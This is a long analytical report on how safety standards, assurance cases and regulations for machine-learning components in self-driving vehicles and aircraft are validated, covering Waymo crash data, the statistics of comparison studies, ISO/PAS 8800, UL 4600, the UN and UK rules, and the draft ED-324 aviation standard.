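Less serious crashes happen often enough to support firmer conclusions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the miles studied, that is about 64 crashes for Waymo and 203 for human drivers, a difference much too large to be chance. The difference varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* lists 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample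 was small.

Waymo itself reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over all 271 million miles, or 55 fewer in total. That implies about three such crashes where Waymo expected 58. Even if luck kept the count low and the long-run average for that mileage is nearer eight, the reduction would still be about 86%.

The doubts concern the 58. Waymo uses police reports to estimate how human drivers would have done, and for injury crashes it adds a 32% correction because people don't report every minor collision. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that this compares new vehicles with expensive sensors to a national fleet full of old cars. They think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Comparing Waymo's vehicles with human-driven cars of the same age and equipment would help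 settle this.

In 2019 Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that accumulated miles alone could justify a claim of safety. Waymo now has a strong direct argument from its miles for injury crashes in the cities where it operates. The campus shuttle's operator can't use this argument, because the shuttle has a different detector and a different ODD. The miles also don't validate any standard, because the record can't show whether the cars would have done worse without whatever standards Waymo followed.

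### What a proper comparison would take

To find out whether a standard makes systems safer, researchers would have to compare systems built to it with similar systems that were not. Suppose that compliance halves the failure rate and that both groups run for the same number of hours, with *a* failures in the compliant group and *b* in the other. Statisticians would work with the logarithm of *b*/*a*, which has a standard error of roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*).

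Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect in a test at the 5% significance level, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). If the compliant group fails at half the rate of the other, the effect is ln 2, or 0.693. Since *b* should then be about twice *a*, the standard error is √(1.5/*a*). Solving 0.693 = 2.8 × √(1.5/*a*) gives about 25 failures in the compliant group and 49 in the other.

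At one failure per million hours, observing those 49 failures would take about 49 million hours, and the compliant group would need the same exposure. Rushby, explaining where aviation's targets come from, imagines a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Each group in the study would need nearly five such fleets, followed until they retired. At the 10⁻⁹ per hour rate expected for catastrophic failures, each group would need about 4,900 fleets. A larger effect would take less exposure to detect. If compliance cut failures tenfold from one per million hours, about 16 million hours per group would be enough, with roughly two failures in the compliant group and 16 in the other.

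Those numbers are still too optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that every failure is independent. A thousand copies of one autopilot share the same design faults and come from one development project. A standard governs how people carry out a project, so researchers would need many separate projects in each group, however many hours each product had run. They also couldn't randomly assign companies to follow the standard. As Graydon and Holloway point out, compliance and safe operation may be correlated because careful developers are good at both.

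Machine learning makes most of this harder. With 1,000 campus shuttles in each group, running ten hours a day, each group would take more than 13 years to reach 49 million hours. If the operators retrained the detectors every three months, the study would span over 50 versions, each of which might miss different people. The committee would probably also revise the standard during that time. Freezing the detectors would solve the statistical problem, but it would keep known faults on the road.

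Researchers also lack thousands of comparable vehicles to study. Driverless vehicles differ in their sensors, speeds and operating areas, and few companies run them at scale. IIHS could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily discloses its mileage, so researchers have no other company's rate to compare it with. ConsumerAffairs notes that other companies do not have to disclose comparable figures.

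### Do assurance cases pass the same test?

Supporters of assurance cases often present them as the remedy for weak standards, so it is fair to ask for the same evidence about them as about standards. In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook signs of danger. She also argued that the literature contained little data on whether safety cases worked.

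The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006. Rushby reports that the independent inquiry, the Nimrod Review, found the aircraft's safety case worthless. The crash shows that an organisation can produce a safety case and fly the aircraft even when the argument is poor. But a single crash can't give a failure rate for the method, just as aviation's good years can't give a success rate for DO-178B.

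If every failure is blamed on misuse of a method, no evidence can count against the method. People often defend safety cases by saying that the one for the Nimrod was badly done and that a proper one would have exposed the danger. They may be right, but the makers of any standard could say the same after any accident.

Rushby offers a better defence of safety cases. He argues that a standard also depends on a safety argument, but committees work it out in discussions that generally go unrecorded. When the standard suits a system badly, nobody can see where the argument fails. An explicit safety case records the argument so that critics can challenge it. He also concedes that a standard draws on the experience of a whole industry, while a safety case may draw only on that of its own authors and a reviewer. For the shuttle, that reviewer would have to judge an unfamiliar side claim, such as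 whether the footage represents the campus, with little past practice as a guide.

Researchers could test whether searching for defeaters counters the bias that Leveson described. They could plant flaws in a set of assurance cases, tell half the reviewers to look for defeaters, and count how many flaws each half finds. At the 2014 workshop, Holloway and a colleague proposed to investigate the more basic question of whether assessors have the skills and education to judge safety arguments at all.

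### Tests that are within reach

Weaker forms of validation cost far less than a 49-million-hour study, and each addresses a different part of the problem. In *A Standard for Standards*, Knight (2012) proposed that committees try out a draft in a "laboratory" before publishing it. Such a pilot project shows whether developers can apply the draft and what it costs them. Collins Aerospace and the FAA learned something similar for Level D by taking a cruising-altitude network through approval.

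Assessor agreement is almost as easy to measure. Suppose two assessors examine the same 100 folders, each passes 80, and they agree on 74. Two people who passed 80% of folders at random would agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so the assessors did only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Here kappa is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. If assessors applying the clause "adequately represent the operating conditions" got this result, the committee would know to rewrite that clause.

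McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to link standards to accident rates and suggests checking whether higher integrity levels at least reduce uncertainty more than lower ones. Experts could begin by reviewing a standard's text, then run experiments with students, and finally examine company data. He suspected that the European railway software standard, EN 50128, would fail this test. Daniels proposed that one team verify an existing open-source program to Level D while another verified it to Level C and then did the extra work for Levels B and A. Counting the defects found at each stage would show how many more the extra work uncovered.

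Researchers who seed faults know in advance what there is to find. For the shuttle, they might mislabel some images, remove every wheelchair user from the training set and copy test images into the training data. Some teams would then check the detector using the standard, and others using their normal methods. If the standard raised the share of faults found from 30% to 60%, about 42 attempts per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Seven teams per group, with six faults each, would supply 42 attempts, though more teams would be safer because results from the same team tend to be similar. Students are easier to recruit than professionals, but their results may not carry over to industry.

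ML has an advantage here because detectors make mistakes often enough to count. Suppose following a clause on training data cut the miss rate from one in 1,000 encounters to one in 2,000. The same 25 and 49 failures would then require about 49,000 test encounters per group, instead of millions of hours on the road. Several teams would each have to train several detectors with the clause and several without it, or the result might reflect one lucky training run. The experiment would measure missed pedestrians, not injuries, but it would still be better evidence for the clause than a committee vote.

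In incident analysis, investigators ask of each crash whether any clause in the standard would have caught the cause, and whether the developers had followed it. This can show that a standard lacks something important, but it can't reveal hazards that have yet to cause an incident. It also needs good records, which the National Research Council committee found scarce for software in 2007. Crashes involving driverless cars are better documented, because American rules have required companies to report them since 2021. According to Infobae, Waymo's vehicles were involved in 797 reported crashes in six months, under a definition that includes any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. IIHS reviewed 736 reports involving automated vehicles and judged that only 22% described a crash that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

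## What guidance exists for self-driving vehicles, and what does it leave to the manufacturer?

In 2019, when Bloomfield and colleagues complained of a lack of validated standards, the car industry's main safety standard was ISO 26262, which deals only with faults. Standards bodies have since published or completed four more documents that manufacturers of driverless vehicles can use. These contain plenty of guidance on specifying, training, testing and monitoring a component like the campus shuttle's pedestrian detector, but no figure for how many pedestrians it may miss. The government rules that now exist for driverless vehicles also mostly leave that figure to the manufacturer.

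### How the documents divide the work

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 would rate the hazard from a fault such as a loose camera connector, then design the shuttle to detect the lost camera signal and stop.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when nothing is broken, for example when a detector mistakes a man crouching beside a suitcase for luggage. This subject is called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger such mistakes, such as unusual postures, and then improve the function, restrict where the vehicle uses it, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

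Neither standard goes into how developers train a network. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both to AI. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, which engineers could use to trace the suitcase mistake to, for example, too few crouching people in the training images. It also applies to some AI that ISO 21448 does not cover, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

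ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, which is done for the whole vehicle. Before the team training the detector can apply ISO/PAS 8800, someone has to use the other standards to establish that a pedestrian could die if the detector misses them, and to determine what the shuttle therefore needs from its detector. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. UL 4600, from the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address.

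The guidance documents differ in age and authority. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026), a survey of research on automated driving, still lists the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) dates ISO/TS 5083 to 2025.

| Document | Edition | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | International standard |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | International standard |
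| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Publicly available specification, marked for revision |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Technical specification |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | American standard |

The two ISO documents that cover AI and automated driving most fully are a publicly available specification and a technical specification. Both types need less agreement among ISO's committees than a full international standard.

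ISO/PAS 8800 might not apply to the shuttle. According to ISO, it covers vehicles in series production, which would exclude a single shuttle that a university workshop had converted. It also excludes the development of AI that is not part of the vehicle. If a camera on a lamp post warned the shuttle about people around a corner, the manufacturer would have to consider how the warnings affected the shuttle, but would need other guidance for developing the camera's neural network.

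### The AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

The specification covers an AI component from its first safety requirements to its replacement. The team starts by turning a requirement on the vehicle into requirements on the AI. Engineers cannot train a network directly from "the shuttle shall not hit pedestrians", so the team must first define the range of inputs that the detector must handle, such as people of any height, up to 20 metres away, between dawn and dusk. They then decide which wrong outputs matter, choose a way to measure them and set a threshold.

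The team would do better to count the detector's misses per encounter than per image, because the two measures can give very different results. If a person comes into view 20 metres ahead of the shuttle, a camera taking ten images a second gives the detector about 36 chances to find them in time. A detector that misses one person in ten in single images could be excellent if its misses are random, or terrible if the one in ten are people in dark coats whom it misses every time.

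Next the team selects the type of AI, the architecture around it and the measures it will use during development. It might add a second sensor, so that both sensors would have to miss a person for the system to fail to detect them. The specification also covers confidence in the software tools that developers use to build and train a model, since a bug in a training tool could damage every network trained with it.

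The dataset has its own lifecycle, which begins with a safety analysis. For the shuttle, this could reveal that the dataset has no images of wheelchair users, which might lead to a death. The team would then write requirements for the dataset, such as a minimum number of images of wheelchair users in each kind of light, and design and collect the set. Verification checks that the set meets those requirements. Validation checks whether the requirements were right for this campus, since they might have missed, for example, that half the students ride electric scooters. The final stage is maintaining the dataset as the people and vehicles on the campus change.

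This part of the specification gives engineers a partial substitute for reviewing a requirements document. A reviewer who can't read the network's weights can ask to see the requirement for wheelchair users and count the images, but still has no rule for how many images are enough.

Engineers test the AI component by itself and again after integrating it with the rest of the system, using both simulated and physical tests. Alongside the testing, they analyse how the system's weaknesses could lead to harm, partly from the test results. For example, if the detector missed three people in trials, all carrying umbrellas, the analysis should lead to more examples of people with umbrellas in the training data, or to a rule that the shuttle stops running when it rains.

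The lifecycle continues after release, when the manufacturer collects field data, evaluates new risks and takes countermeasures, which may include retraining the network, validating it again, obtaining fresh approval and redeploying it. The manufacturer must also re-evaluate the safety argument periodically. For example, if the shuttle fails to detect a student dressed as a large cardboard robot at the start of term, the operator may have to retrain the detector. The original claim would then rest on 30,000 test encounters with a network the shuttle no longer uses.

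All this work supports an assurance argument. The specification includes an example structure for one and discusses how to combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. But ISO states in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on what would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because the applications vary widely and the technology is changing quickly. Instead, the specification offers principles for building an argument specific to each project.

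Leaving the numbers to the manufacturer is reasonable, since no single miss rate would suit every operational design domain (ODD). But it limits what a buyer can learn from a certificate of conformity. Two manufacturers could both follow the whole lifecycle and produce detectors whose miss rates differ by a factor of ten, and the buyer could not tell from the certificates which detector had the lower rate.

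### How UL 4600 handles a topic

UL 4600 goes further in setting requirements for the safety case itself. Its clauses name topics that the case must cover, and most list hazards, pitfalls and kinds of evidence for the developer to consider. Developers must always address some of these prompts, but they can set others aside by explaining why they do not apply, and can treat the rest as advice.

One of UL 4600's clauses on perception covers the ontology, which is the set of categories into which a system sorts what it detects. The developer has to define the categories and argue that they cover the ODD acceptably. The shuttle's developer might start with pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and animals. An assessor could then ask where a person on a mobility scooter or a toddler on a parent's shoulders belongs, and reject the case if the developer has no answer. The clause doesn't set a percentage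 of objects that the categories must cover, so the developer proposes and defends a meaning for "acceptable", and the assessor decides whether the argument is good enough.

Rushby conceded that a safety case may draw only on the experience of the people who wrote it. This method addresses that weakness because its prompts collect mistakes that others have already made or foreseen, so a small company does not have to think of cases like the mobility scooter on its own. However, the method relies heavily on assessors agreeing about what is acceptable. Researchers could check whether they do with an agreement study of the kind described earlier.

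### What the manufacturer still has to decide

The five documents would give the shuttle's manufacturer a much better list of questions about its detector, but the manufacturer would still have to answer the hardest ones itself.

The tolerable miss rate is the most obvious decision left to the manufacturer. So far the operator has accepted one miss in 10,000 encounters, but that average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that one encounter in 200 involves a wheelchair user and that the detector misses one in 100 of them. If it misses one in 20,000 other people, it still meets the criterion overall, although it misses wheelchair users 200 times as often. The manufacturer has to decide whether to set separate limits, and for which groups.

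Setting separate limits for different groups increases the amount of data needed. Testing whether the detector misses no more than one in 10,000 wheelchair users would take about 30,000 encounters with wheelchair users and no misses. On a campus where they make up one encounter in 200, the shuttle would have to record six million encounters to include that many. At 1,000 encounters a day, this would take over 16 years. The manufacturer could stage the encounters with volunteers instead, but would then need a side claim that people who know they are in a trial move as people normally do on campus, including when they are in a hurry.

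The TIGARS project, which tested a real vehicle, found that judging whether tests are representative is harder than it sounds. Bloomfield and colleagues reported the tests in February 2020, before UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 or ISO/TS 5083 had come out, but few trials of these newer documents on real vehicles have been published, and the TIGARS vehicle was similar to the shuttle. It was a golf cart that used the YOLO vision software, a stereo camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The team tested the cart's control system on a simulated road, and also ran the cart on rollers in a room where printed panels stood in for cars and people.

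In the room, YOLO recognised the printed car so rarely that tests with it were almost impossible. It often labelled the panel a "bed", probably because of the white space around the picture. A single brake command, even a mistaken one, brought the cart to a complete stop before it could accelerate again. The lidar, meant to catch objects in the camera's blind spot, missed some or misjudged their distance. None of these problems had appeared in the simulation.

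Both the physical tests and the simulation had defects. The "bed" result reflected the panel more than how YOLO detects cars on a road, and shrinking all the distances to fit the room made the cart's sensors less accurate. The simulation processed only about 57 seconds of events in each minute, and its timing varied from run to run, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that even when such tests give the expected results, it is unclear whether anyone can trust them. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on virtual and physical testing, but a manufacturer that followed it would still have to judge whether to trust its own tests.

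Even the repairs involve choices about risk. The TIGARS team proposed that the cart should brake only after several consecutive signals, to avoid unnecessary braking. But if the shuttle waited for three signals at ten a second, it would react 0.2 seconds later to a real person and travel another 0.8 metres, on top of its stopping distance of 5 metres.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted rules for automated driving that require a safety case, which manufacturers could previously treat as good practice. The rules come in two legal texts because countries belong to two different treaties. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is the version for members of a 1998 agreement, which include the United States. The regulation takes effect in a country only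 when that country writes it into its own law. The other text, provisionally numbered 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

Regulation 185 is not yet binding. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a shorter estimate of roughly a month.

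Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft from January, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The manufacturer must make the case, through claims, arguments and evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also run a safety management system with internal and independent audits, monitor its vehicles in service, and report safety-related occurrences to the authorities.

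The draft sets no numerical level of safety. Its performance requirements are qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". UN News reports that a system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The shuttle's manufacturer would have to make that comparison without a figure for human drivers, since nobody is likely to have recorded how often competent drivers overlook pedestrians on a campus at 15 km/h.

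This was deliberate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules can therefore cover both a shuttle and a motorway lorry without a separate test for each, but approval authorities in different countries may disagree about what counts as unreasonable risk. Under the 1958 agreement, an approval from a lenient authority would carry over to countries with stricter authorities.

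The drafting group is preparing a document to reduce such disagreements. It was still a draft when it was due to go before the responsible working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China has based a national regulation on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but describes them as the beginning of a framework rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology.

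### British law

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* explains that a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. A shuttle with an attendant who watches the road and is ready to brake would not qualify.

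The meaning of "safely" will depend on a Statement of Safety Principles, which the government published in draft on 17 June 2026. Under the Act, the principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The draft's ten principles, listed in National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026), describe behaviour, such as detecting hazards and responding to them proactively, and set no numerical targets. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade association techUK, supports this approach but calls for more guidance on how to apply the principles.

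The standard of a careful and competent driver is demanding and hard to apply. Crash statistics include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a manufacturer has to estimate how much better a careful driver would have done. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers must also use comparable locations and circumstances and be sufficiently representative of Great Britain, so Waymo's record in Phoenix would be weak evidence for a shuttle in Leeds.

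Under the sixth principle, self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The shuttle's detector would be hard to reconcile with this if it met its overall miss rate but missed wheelchair users much more often than other people. The draft does not define "disproportionate", so the manufacturer would have to propose a limit and persuade the government to accept it.

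The ten principles do not require a safety case or an audit. The regulations on vehicle authorisation might, but the government has not settled them yet. It closed a call for evidence on these regulations in March 2026, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) notes that it had not published a formal response. The principles still need Parliament's approval, and Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) says the full framework is expected in late 2027.

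Monitoring has a firmer basis, because the Act gives the government powers to monitor safety data. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the Secretary of State must also assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year, including whether it is consistent with the principles. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, criticise the draft principles for not expressly covering data collection or monitoring. That is a fair criticism of the principles, though the powers exist elsewhere in the Act. But an annual fleet review can't reveal much about a system with only one or two shuttles, which might run for years without a crash even if their detector is poor.

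The shuttle may not have to wait until 2027, because in April 2026 the government laid regulations for a permit scheme covering automated passenger services on public roads. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) says the safety of these services "will be independently assessed, monitored and enforced". The operator would face some outside scrutiny before the rest of the framework is complete.

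### American federal rules

In the EU, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle, self-driving or not, before anyone can sell it. Manufacturers in the United States instead certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues.

A Sidley review in March 2026 found no federal regulation for automated driving systems, so the federal government did not require a safety case, an audit or a particular level of safety. Companies must report crashes, but a manufacturer does not have to justify its detector to a federal regulator before carrying passengers.

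American officials helped write the UN rules, and in January NHTSA asked the public in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) how the draft might relate to future domestic action. Adopting the draft would be difficult because federal law requires American standards to be specific and objective. A requirement that a car stop from a given speed within a given distance qualifies, but a requirement that the manufacturer show the risk is not unreasonable probably doesn't, since two competent people could read the same safety case and disagree. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, though the text may influence what NHTSA regards as credible evidence.

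For now, a company selling the same shuttle in several countries would need a full safety case where the UN regulation applied, but could choose how much of it to share with US federal regulators. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, could change this by expanding NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replacing state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

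## What guidance exists for aircraft, and why do regulators disagree about it?

Aviation's main standard for machine learning is still a draft, whereas manufacturers of driverless vehicles have finished documents to work from. EUROCAE and SAE International, whose joint group reviewed the older standards, have been preparing the draft as ED-324 and ARP6983. The European and American regulators both accept that the older standards leave a gap, but they have started to deal with machine learning in different ways. They disagree about whether general rules or individual approvals should come first, and about how much a developer's working methods should count compared with tests of the finished network.

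Suppose a company wants approval for a landing aid. A camera in the aircraft's nose films the runway, a neural network estimates how many metres left or right of the centreline the aircraft is, and a display shows the pilot the estimate.

### What the draft standard asks for

ED-324 fits between standards that aviation already uses. ARP4754 covers an aircraft's systems as a whole, while DO-178C and DO-254 cover individual pieces of software and hardware. ED-324 covers the "machine-learning constituent". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, describes this as one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them, which engineers assess as a single unit. The landing aid's constituent would include the step that crops and brightens each camera image. Assessing the network and this processing together makes sense because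 a network trained on brightened images might fail if the aircraft's version left that step out.

Engineers often draw a development project as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to a finished component, then up the right side through tests of the component and the whole system. The draft's lifecycle joins two Vs into a W. The first V produces a trained model, and the second puts it into the aircraft.

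The team starts the first V by writing requirements for the constituent, for example that the landing aid's estimate must be within 3 metres of the truth in daylight. Next, in data management, the team sets quality criteria, collects and prepares the images, and divides them into three sets: one to train the network, one to compare candidate versions, and one for the final test. If the training and final test sets both contained frames from the same landing, the network would do well on the test partly because it had been trained on nearly identical images. In model design, the team then builds, trains and optimises the network.

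Like ISO/PAS 8800, the draft separates validation of the requirements from verification against them. Validation would include checking whether a 3-metre error is tolerable on a narrow runway. Verification covers the datasets, the data processing and the trained model.

In the second V, programmers turn the model into code for the aircraft's computer, and DO-178C and DO-254 apply unchanged.

### Checking the installed model against the trained one

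Converting a network for a smaller computer can subtly change its behaviour, so engineers have to compare the two versions after integration. Rounding is one cause. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but running a network can take millions of additions, and the aircraft's computer may do them in a different order from the original computer.

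The draft therefore places a written description of the model between the two Vs. The description defines every operation in the network and how they combine, and leaves out details that matter only during training. Programmers build the aircraft's version from this description and must preserve the model's "semantics", roughly its behaviour.

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA propose using an error budget to make that requirement testable. A developer could instead repeat every test of the trained model on the aircraft's computer, or reproduce the training software's arithmetic exactly. The researchers consider exact reproduction very costly, and it works for only one version of the training software.

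Suppose the landing aid may be wrong by at most 3 metres on any test image, and the trained network's worst error is 2.6 metres. Write *f*(*x*) for the true offset in image *x*, *f*₁(*x*) for the trained network's estimate and *f*₂(*x*) for the installed network's estimate. Then

|*f*(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)| ≤ |*f*(*x*) − *f*₁(*x*)| + |*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)|.

The first term on the right is never more than 2.6 metres. The installed network therefore meets the requirement if the two networks never differ by more than 0.4 metres on the test images. If the trained network's error had reached the full 3 metres, the installed one would have to match it exactly. Valot and colleagues derive similar budgets for average error and other common measures. For a network that sorts images into classes, the budget depends on how many answers could change if its scores shifted by the permitted amount.

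A small budget calls for a more detailed description of the model. They define four levels:

- The first level gives only the mathematics.
- The second adds the number format and what happens when a result does not fit. An 8-bit whole number runs from −128 to 127, for example, so it cannot hold 127 + 1.
- The third fixes the order of every operation.
- The fourth assigns the operations to particular parts of the hardware, so that both versions give identical results.

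In trials on several industrial networks, they found that converted versions could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers.

This guarantee covers only the test images. If an unusually bright image outside the test set made a number overflow, the two networks could disagree by far more than 0.4 metres without anyone noticing. Engineers can reduce this risk fairly easily, because they can compare the networks without knowing the true offset. They could run both on a million unlabelled images and look for disagreements. But this would miss any mistake that both networks made, for example on snow-covered runways.

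### Publication dates and excluded systems

The joint committee dates from 2019. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) presented the lifecycle that was to form the core of the standard, then numbered AS6983. The text had reached draft 5B by December 2023. About 40 members met in Brazil that month to work on it, and more than 100 joined online (SAE Update, 2024).

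SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and brought in about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE (2025) opened the draft to public comment from the start of August until mid-September. The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but the standard was not published that month. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee had also planned to publish worked use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but the page now lists them for June 2027. That delay also matters because the draft sets objectives and lets developers choose their methods, so examples would help developers and assessors interpret it the same way.

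The first edition of ED-324, once published, will apply only up to design assurance level C. Level C is one step above Level D and covers failures with major effects, such as a large increase in the crew's workload. The landing aid might qualify if it is used as a display that the pilot checks against the view outside. If the same network steered an airliner onto the runway in fog, a failure could cause a crash, so the developer could not use ED-324.

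The first edition also covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a network on examples labelled with the right answers, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. It leaves out information security and human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in separate reports. The committee defends these limits as a cautious response to a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues say its members have not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B, so a later edition may not include those levels soon.

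### The European route

EASA began with concept papers, which set out the evidence it expects from applicants but are not law. Their central idea is learning assurance, the planned activities meant to show that errors in a data-driven learning process have been found and corrected. Developers must also show that the resulting model performs well enough, still works when its inputs are disturbed, and generalises to data it was not trained on.

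EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, sorts systems into four levels by the role they leave to people. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without feeding into decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels, which depend on how bad a failure would be. The landing aid is at Level 1 because it only informs the pilot, but it could need a high design assurance level if pilots relied on it in fog.

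According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only supervised learning done before the system enters service, and it won't accept ML constituents at Levels A or B. Developers also can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

EASA's objectives often leave the hard work to the developer. For instance, the developer must define an ODD for the ML constituent and trace it to the conditions in which the whole system operates, which EASA calls the "operational domain". (EASA reserves "ODD" for the constituent.) The landing aid's operational domain might include "daylight". The developer would have to translate that into ranges for the network's inputs, such as the sun's angle and the contrast of the image, and say how often each value occurs.

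Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not prescribe how to define a system's operational design domain (ODD). They developed a table format for doing so and tried it on a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Their ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use, which gives the developer more to check the data against, but the trial did not show that the added detail led to a safer network.

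*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) cites other researchers' harsher criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all. An applicant can discuss an unverifiable objective with EASA while it is only in a concept paper, but the problem becomes more serious once the objective is in a regulation.

EASA has already started that step. On 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wants these to be a framework it can extend across aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second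 proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

Meanwhile, EASA has moved on to harder systems in its concept papers. On 3 June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03, the last paper planned under its current roadmap, and took comments until 12 August. The paper adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and representations (EASA, 2026). EASA is therefore exploring operations with no person present before settling its rules for systems that assist a pilot.

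### The American route

The FAA has not proposed a comparable set of rules. It set out its plan in the 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, whose first principle is to use existing aviation requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. American rules for aircraft equipment make this easier because they mostly set goals that apply whether or not a system contains a neural network. The system must perform its intended function and must not introduce an unacceptable hazard.

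The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service, and calls for different assurance methods for each. The FAA intends to start with low-risk uses and adjust its methods as it gains experience. It also tells people to treat AI as a tool rather than a colleague, because the designer remains responsible for what the system does.

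When existing guidance does not answer a question about a particular project, the applicant and the FAA settle it through an issue paper, which records the question and how the applicant will show compliance. The landing aid's maker might use one to agree with the FAA on what evidence should replace code coverage.

The FAA has also paid for research into broader methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published in June on work done between 2021 and 2024, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. These recommendations fit poorly with a preference for existing methods, although a research report does not set FAA policy. The project also examined run-time assurance, in which a simpler system monitors the network during flight and takes over if necessary. For example, a monitor could compare the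 landing aid's estimate with satellite navigation and blank the display if the two disagreed by more than 10 metres.

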